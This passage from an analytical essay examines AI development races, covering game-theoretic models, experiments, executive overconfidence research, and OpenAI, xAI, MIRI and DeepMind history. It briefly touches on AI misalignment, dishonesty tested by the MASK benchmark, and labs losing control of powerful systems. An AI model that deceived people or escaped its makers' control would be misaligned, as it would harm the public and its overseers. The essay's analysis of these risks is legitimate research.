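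They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both states run dangerous tests, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take less care. In the two-team example with e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, giving the loser's precautions equal weight cuts the safety level from 1 to 0.5, which raises the risk from 0 to 50%. Counting both sides' precautions seems closer to the case of AI, since a lab that comes second will also have built and tested powerful systems.

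The American missile programme is their example of a mistaken belief about a rival. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built its own. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the prediction that a competitor who thinks it is behind will rush, but it shows only that the United States built quickly, not that it neglected safety. The mistaken belief also cannot explain all of the build-up, because the United States kept building after 1961 and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

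Decisiveness is partly a matter of belief too. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of how to build one. American spending on the bomb then rose enormously, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that less of it went to safety relative to performance. They attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain much of the hurry.

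If this model is right, believing that AGI is feasible and near could be more dangerous than believing that one's own team is ahead. Researchers who are sure that the current approach will work have reason to think that a little more speed will decide the race. They would then expect precautions to hurt their chances of winning, whether their team is ahead or behind.

### When labs can watch each other and stop

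In the models described so far, teams choose their precautions once. Real labs can see at least some of what their rivals do, and slow down or speed up in response. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model these responses. In both, the race has no finish line, and firms earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does, until a disaster ends everyone's profits.

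Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the technology never goes beyond a certain ceiling. At that ceiling, a firm would want to stop even if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm is too optimistic about its future lead, so it goes further than it would with accurate beliefs. With one set of parameters from the paper's examples, the ceiling comes when the rate of disaster reaches 0.8 per unit of time. If being ahead brought no extra share of the prize, the firms would stop at 0.3.

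If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. When detection is imperfect, distrust can have the same effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and if the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A lab's beliefs about its rivals can therefore be as dangerous as its beliefs about its own chances. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

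In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If disaster occurs at a rate below 0.5 once technology is ahead of safety research, two evenly matched firms cannot agree to keep pace with safety research, because either would gain by racing. At rates between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

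In the 2026 model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop an AI system internally for a long time before its rival finds out, it can build a large lead. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if rivals find out quickly. Ignorance made the race safer in the 2013 model, but teams there chose their precautions once and could not react to each other's moves. Labs can react, so the 2026 result is the better guide to whether they should reveal their progress to one another. It still assumes only two firms, both of which know how dangerous the technology is.

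That last assumption is the most relevant to founders' beliefs. Firms in this model hold back because they fear losing future profits. If both firms believed the disaster rate was 0.4 when it was 1.2, they would race, even though accurate beliefs could have kept them to a safe pace.

### If disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity cannot exceed 1, so a rival's success can be as bad as a disaster but never worse. A founder who thinks AGI could kill everyone would presumably rather lose to a competitor than have that happen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of winning, and if it is large enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm is smaller,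 the front-runner may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence encourages racing in this model too, whereas moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It treats the catastrophe as equally bad for all players whoever causes it, so the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy or wait. If a lab expects a 20% chance of disaster whether it launches or its rival does, then making the disaster ten times worse gives it no more reason to let the rival go first.

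The two results differ on whether one competitor's restraint lowers the total risk. It may not if a rival will launch anyway, but if a lab is well ahead, its pause means that nobody launches for a while, and the size of the disaster matters again to its decision. A lab that believes it has a large lead therefore has more reason to think its caution would lower the total risk.

Weak competitors don't always take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, a laggard that faces a moderately hostile rival or is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this result was exploratory.

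### More teams, and teams that do not calculate

More competitors usually, but not always, mean more danger. In the 2013 model with private knowledge, extra teams raise the risk when skill matters little but lower it when skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and divide it between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed. Once the market passes a certain size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a founder could join a race even if they expect winning to leave them worse off.

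Teams may also follow habit or imitate others instead of working out the best response. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers who copy whatever has worked well so far. If ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and a short race is enough to win the prize, unsafe development tends to spread when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safe development. It spreads less when some developers have many more connections than others. Developers in a race can therefore cut corners without having any view of their own chances.

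### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous launch can happen without any rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can act alone and wants only what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of the action with some random error. A harmful action will go ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it worthwhile.

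Suppose a system is not safe to launch, and each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is 41%. In general it is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is each lab's chance of error and N is the number of labs. With ten labs, it would be 65%. If overconfidence about safety doubled each lab's chance of error to 20%, five labs would reach 67%. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%.

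The formula assumes that the labs' errors are independent. Frontier labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they probably share some blind spots. If five labs all made exactly the same errors, the chance of a launch would stay at 10%. If their errors only partly overlapped, the chance would be between 10% and 41%, but the overlap would also make agreement between labs weaker evidence of safety.

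Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a choice of this kind in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with starting Britain's atomic bomb project, and leave open whether it was a mistake. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

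A lab can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if every other lab has decided against launching, so it should estimate the launch's value on that assumption. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above 0. If two people are able to act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four are, at least 1.

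The same problem can stop a good plan that needs everyone's agreement. If a pause works only if all five labs join, and each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the pause is harmful, the chance that the pause fails is again 41%.

A founder who believes that no other lab is close has a reason to skip this correction, because the unilateralist's curse arises only when several actors could each release a system. But rivals may be closer than they look. Some may already have built a similar system and decided not to release it, in which case the founder would wrongly conclude from the lack of a release that they were behind.

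## In practice, is it the confident or those falling behind who cut corners?

In the race model, a team drops its precautions if it thinks it is losing and keeps more of them if it overrates its lead. No study has tested both halves of that prediction on the same people. The best evidence about people who fall behind comes from an online game, and most of the evidence about confident people comes from research on chief executives.

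### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them at random. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

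Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they got 2 points each, and if both chose Safe, they got 1 each. But at the end of the race, a setback could wipe out all of a player's earnings from it, though only if that player had won or tied. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

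These are a player's expected earnings, in points, from a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always choose Safe | Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it raises a player's expected earnings by at least two thirds in every group. If both players choose Unsafe throughout, they do slightly better than two Safe players when the maximum risk is 10%, but lose almost everything when it is 90%. A player too far behind to catch up has no reason to play Safe, because Unsafe pays more in each round and a loser cannot suffer a setback. A losing player therefore has much the same reason to take risks in the game as in the race model.

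Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their appetite for risk did not predict what they did in the race. The researchers measured that appetite by offering six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

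The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in models that also account for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. Besides their level of risk, the groups differed in when they played and in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

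### How solid is the effect of falling behind?

After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. This analysis was exploratory, so its results need confirming with new players. In their fullest logistic regression model, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), and less likely the further ahead they were (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). For a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to 65%, while one more step of lead would lower it to 43%.

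Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the second result as a fear of falling behind, but it is fragile. It only just reaches the usual threshold of p = 0.05. When they left out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). It also describes only players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest model gives the effect in the other cases:

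| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Most choices followed an Unsafe one, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. In the simpler models, which estimate one effect of position for all players, the coefficient for being ahead is also slightly positive.

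However, a positive coefficient does not show that being ahead makes people reckless. Players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so the leaders are disproportionately people who would choose it in any position. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, but probably not all of it. Being behind could therefore have a larger effect than the models show.

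The response to a rival's Unsafe choice is better supported, because it appears in every version of the main analysis. But it too weakens, to a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), in the type of model the researchers preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others. Without that allowance, two players who are both inclined to choose Unsafe will look as if they are copying each other even if they are not.

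A player's position is also a poor substitute for what they believed about their chances. Both players could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, but the researchers did not ask them how likely they thought they were to win. A founder may trail a rival by a year and still expect to overtake it, or lead and expect to lose. Skill played no part in the race, so players had little opportunity to overrate their ability. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt everyone.

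### Confident chief executives

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) judged chief executives' overconfidence by what they did with their own money, because their answers to a direct question would be hard to trust. Large companies often pay their chief executives partly in options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive's job and savings already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in valuable options fairly early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they repeatedly failed to reduce their financial dependence on the company.

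Malmendier and Tate's most conservative measure identified anyone who had ever held an option until the last year of its life, typically the tenth. Of 661 chief executives, 85 had done so. Another measure identified executives who, in most of the years they traded, bought more of their own company's shares than they sold. Executives with inside knowledge of good news would also hold on to their options, but these executives do not seem to have had such knowledge. Malmendier and Tate report that those who held very valuable options past the fifth year did no better on average than if they had cashed them in and bought an index of large American companies, and beat the index only 46% of the time.

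In Moore and Healy's terms, this is overestimation, because the executives thought the company would do better under their leadership than it did. It is not overprecision, since options are worth more when the price could move a long way, so someone who is too sure of the future share price sees less value in keeping one.

Malmendier and Tate's model shows how such a belief would affect spending. Suppose an executive overrates the return on every project by 20%. A company with plenty of cash will keep investing until the last dollar seems to return a dollar but really returns about 83 cents (1/1.2). If cash is short, the executive will be reluctant to sell new shares because the market seems to undervalue them. Overconfident executives should therefore increase investment more than others when cash comes in.

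Data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994 support this. On one measure of overconfidence, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 23 cents more investment under an overconfident chief executive than under other chief executives. On the last-year measure, the gap was 50 cents among the fifth of companies that most needed to sell shares to raise money, but it was not statistically significant among the rest. Frontier labs also depend heavily on outside money. If their leaders behave the same way, a large investment will speed up a confident lab more than a cautious one.

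Confident executives also support more innovation. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) used the options measure to study patents. The 2010 version, which covers 290 companies and 627 chief executives, found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The increase was larger in more competitive industries, and the companies' research tended to change direction. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend before the new executive arrived, which suggests that the rise wasn't due to boards hiring confident people when innovation was already picking up.

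Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, similarly found that from 1993 to 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and obtained more patents for the same research spending. The gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. An earlier version of the paper, which also measured confidence from press coverage, reports that these companies' share returns were more volatile but their sales and return on assets were no lower.

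Risk tolerance, rather than mistaken beliefs, could explain some of these results. A chief executive who doesn't mind risk will hold options longer and approve riskier research. Malmendier and Tate argue that such a person would be more willing to borrow, so their investment should depend less on cash flow, not more. That is a reasonable defence of their own result, but risk tolerance could still explain the results on patents and volatility, since it would increase both.

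None of these studies measured whether confident executives skipped safety checks. The executives did take more risk with shareholders' money, often with good results in innovative industries. But the stock market reacts more negatively when an overconfident executive buys another company. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that such executives may overestimate how well they can control a larger organisation. An AI lab would make the equivalent error if it overestimated its control over a more powerful system, which made disaster more likely in the race model.

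### Biologists who fear being beaten

Evidence on how carefully people work is easier to find in science, where other researchers can inspect the results. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. Each structure comes with objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail the experiment captured. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

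Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely than projects at the 10th to be part of a race between teams. Biologists finished the more promising projects more than two months faster, but they worked less carefully, and the structures they produced were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. They would have faced the same difficulty with harder proteins, but the link between high potential and low quality was weaker in their work. This suggests that the race to publish first caused at least some of the drop in quality.

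Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed the competition was strong. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to testing how beliefs about a race affect working scientists, because only the belief changed. A survey cannot show that they would do the same in their own laboratories, though the protein data suggest they would.

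In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush because a valuable project attracts more teams, which makes it more likely that someone else will publish first. They cannot see how far their rivals have got, so they do not rush out of knowledge that they are behind. A researcher could therefore be talented, confident and possibly ahead, and still cut corners. This effect may be strongest for AGI, since the people who expect most from it have the most reason to think that others are pursuing it too.

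Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality in the protein structures, usually by running a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But if a hurried AI lab loses control of a powerful system, it may be impossible to repair the damage by repeating the work more carefully.

### What Musk did when he thought he was losing

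Musk's private estimates give a rare view of a founder who thought his side was behind. The earliest is in one of his emails that OpenAI (2024) published while he was suing the company. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", so in the race model's terms he felt strong enmity as well as doubt about his own side's chances.

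He responded by demanding higher pay offers to attract talent, a "high sense of urgency" and a significant achievement within six to nine months. He did not suggest dropping any precautions, but OpenAI had barely started and had few in place.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's researchers were much more hopeful. In July, Sutskever told Musk that in as little as four years, overnight experiments might have enough computing power to give an "actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find one within two to four more years, and he wanted to expand OpenAI from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. In August, an OpenAI system beat top human players in one-on-one matches of the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk called the result "the triggering event" for the company's next step. His demand for majority ownership and initial control came after this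 success.

The talks failed in September. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed immediate and dramatic action. OpenAI says that he had proposed making it part of Tesla. He left in February, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only organisation he believed could raise enough money. In December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

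Musk's 2016 estimate was about DeepMind's chance of building AGI, while the one from December 2018 was about whether OpenAI could stay relevant if nothing changed, so the figures don't show a steady fall in his confidence. He may also have exaggerated his pessimism as a bargaining tactic when he warned of "certain failure", since he was urging OpenAI to join a company he ran. By December he had left OpenAI and had less to gain, so the 0% is probably closer to what he believed.

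On the day Musk predicted certain failure for OpenAI, Brockman replied that it had the most talented team in the field for its size and was "uniquely" on course to solve safety within three years, at least in broad outline. Yet he also called for a major expansion. Both men wanted far more money and computing power, which suggests that the cost of AI research shaped their plans more than their views of the odds did.

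OpenAI's leaders may also have been too confident about safety. Sutskever had promised in July 2017 that the company would "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system) by the end of August, but researchers were still working on the problem years later. Brockman's email also asked for more effort on safety, though, so his optimism had not persuaded him that safety needed less work.

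The race model doesn't allow for a departure like Musk's. In the model, a team with almost no chance of winning can only gamble, but a real founder can leave and start again with more money or more control. Musk did start again, with xAI, and because it was a late entrant, its conduct is a better test of whether a lab that is behind takes less care.

### xAI's safety record

In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Other labs usually publish a model card, a document that describes a model and the tests its makers ran on it. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes two critics from rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek all published such information. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the best practices of other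 major labs.

Both critics worked for competitors, but Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had problems with their safety evaluations. The complaint that xAI had not published its tests was also easy to check, though it does not show that xAI ran none. According to Fortune (2025), the Future of Life Institute had recently found that none of the major AI companies was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI and has also funded Han's research on AI races.

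xAI later published its first model card and a Risk Management Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a system is safe to release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on a blog that monitors AI companies, criticises the test that xAI chose for misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The post's author argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even as a test of honesty, a limit of one in two is very lenient. xAI did say that it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. When the post appeared on the blog, about two weeks after the framework, xAI had not replied to the criticism.

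In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI seventh in its safety index, down from fourth, and gave it a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

xAI's record does not follow Musk's stated beliefs about its chances. It released Grok 4 without a safety report two months before his first hopeful post about Grok 5, and it still received a failing grade the following summer. If low odds had caused the poor safety work, it should have improved as he became more hopeful. If confidence had caused it, it should not have started so early. A habit of releasing products quickly or a lack of safety staff could explain both periods, and so could pressure to catch up, since a founder can become more hopeful while his company is still behind.

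The index as a whole gives some support to the idea that leading companies take more care, because the three with the highest grades were also among the leaders in capability. But those three are well-funded and have years of safety research behind them, so their lead may not be the reason for their grades. Meta, which was also trying to catch up, rose from sixth to fourth. The institute also found that the largest companies, the leaders among them, had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. Confidence did not always lead to haste, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, shortly after Altman had called AGI very close.

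## Do researchers share less once they think they are close?

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's co-founder and head, Demis Hassabis, emailed Musk about the new lab's enthusiasm for open-source AI. He warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and could be "actually very dangerous". He pointed Musk to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for counter-arguments.

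Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces Sutskever's reply from the court records. Sutskever wrote that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities rise very suddenly. He argued that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For now, he wrote, sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

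OpenAI (2024) left out the words about recruitment when it quoted this email in a public answer to Musk's lawsuit. Those words show that Sutskever valued openness partly because it helped OpenAI recruit, before any question of safety arose.

Other early messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* support the same conclusion. In November 2015 Altman proposed that OpenAI's board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The following March, Brockman drafted an answer to a *Wired* fact-checker, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. Sutskever thought at the time that nobody could build AI yet, because "we lack key ideas". OpenAI's founders chose openness when they thought AI was out of reach, and already expected to share less as it came nearer. This is the most direct evidence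 that beliefs about how close AI is affect sharing, but it shows only what the founders intended.

### Why a lab might close as AGI approaches

Suppose publishing helps a lab hire, which cuts the time it needs to build AGI by 10%, but also lets its rivals catch up by a year. If AGI is 20 years away, the lab gains two years and loses one. If AGI is five years away, it gains six months and still loses a year. A lab that cares only about its lead should stop publishing once it thinks AGI is less than ten years away, even if its values haven't changed.

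A lab that is behind has less to lose by publishing, however near it thinks AGI is. How much researchers share should therefore depend on whether they think their own team is ahead, as well as on how near they think AGI is. But a lab that leads in any valuable product has the same reason not to publish, so it is hard to tell whether a secretive lab is protecting its path to AGI or just a profitable chatbot.

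Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a reason to share less that is unrelated to profit. Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term, but that openness about code and science could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. As in the race model, a smaller lead would leave the leading lab less room for precautions.

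Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy is best overall. Openness can spread AI's benefits more widely and make it harder for one group to control them. The faster progress it brings may also be good for people alive today, even if it adds to the risk for later generations. He thought openness about safety techniques and a lab's goals was plausibly good whether priority goes to people alive today or to later generations. A lab that becomes secretive for his reasons should therefore hold back its methods but keep sharing its safety research.

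### OpenAI from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. By then, Sutskever had told Musk that AGI might be only several years away.

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights), was the first big test. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model's weights, training data or training code. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It quoted the Charter's publishing clause and called the decision an experiment.

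OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In May it published a model with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners the two larger ones. Solaiman (2019) explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI spaced out the releases to allow time to study risks and benefits. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI found no malicious uses of the versions already available, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling built their own copy in August. OpenAI released the full model that November.

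Opinion at the time was divided over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 in full. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, which its author thought had received little careful attention. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the original fear "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading the company to release systems gradually and learn from their use.

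The case of GPT-2 shows that a lab can withhold a model for safety reasons and then release it when the harm doesn't appear. It is much weaker evidence about whether researchers share less when they think AGI is close, since OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam.

OpenAI's secrecy about its methods came later and lasted longer. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data, although the company sold access to the model and did not release its weights. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the new model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons.

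In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy "as the competitive side". A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said AI was still in "the competitive phase", and that safety would become the main reason for secrecy once models were more capable. He gave the example of an AI system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself. These statements are fairly credible, because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

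He also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly, because AGI would be so powerful. He had already expected in 2016 to become less open, so what he was willing to say in public had changed more than his views.

Since then, as OpenAI has grown more confident, it has become more closed in some ways and more open in others. In September 2024 it hid the raw reasoning of its model o1 from users, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. But in January 2025 Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over releasing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue wasn't the top priority. OpenAI released an open model that August, as Fortune reported, while keeping its strongest models closed.

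In his April 2026 principles, Altman does not promise to publish research. He writes that OpenAI wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but customers can use a system without learning how it works. OpenAI now releases some details it once withheld. For instance, coverage of GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 included the number of chips used to train it. By then the company was calling AGI close or already here, so it did not become more secretive in every respect as AGI seemed to approach.

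### A safety group that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI under control, is a useful comparison because it had no product to protect. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its head, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from publishing. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to researchers' worries about openness.

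MIRI feared that ideas for making AI safe might also make it more capable. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation so that errors do not go unnoticed. It makes computers more reliable but not faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, though it looks just as harmless. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble.

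MIRI also intended the policy to speed up research. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas they might later regret publishing, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

Soares's view of timing is almost the reverse of Sutskever's. He argued that if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how it was built, so publishing them would be less dangerous. MIRI chose secrecy partly because AGI might be further off. Both men could be right, because a lab close to AGI may have the last idea needed to build it, while a small theoretical group is more likely to affect a field that still has years to develop. The decision to share depends on how much researchers think their own ideas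 could change the outcome, and being close to AGI is only one reason to think they could.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought research would still go faster overall. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new line of research had largely failed. Because the work was secret, other researchers could learn little from the failure, though secrecy may not have caused it. MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach, a change readers discussed in response to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

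### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google's openness helped a competitor. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI later based GPT-2 and GPT-4. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, formed by merging Google's two main AI groups, had tightened its rules on publication. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

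The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their account suggests that the main motive was commercial, since investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to companies such as OpenAI. This doesn't fit the idea that a lab shares less because it thinks it is ahead. But Hassabis expected AGI within five to ten years at the time, so he may also have had the safety reasons he gave Musk in 2016.

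Meta has changed direction more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because governments and large institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. He also thought Meta would lose little by sharing, since competition was too strong for any single model to give its maker a massive advantage.

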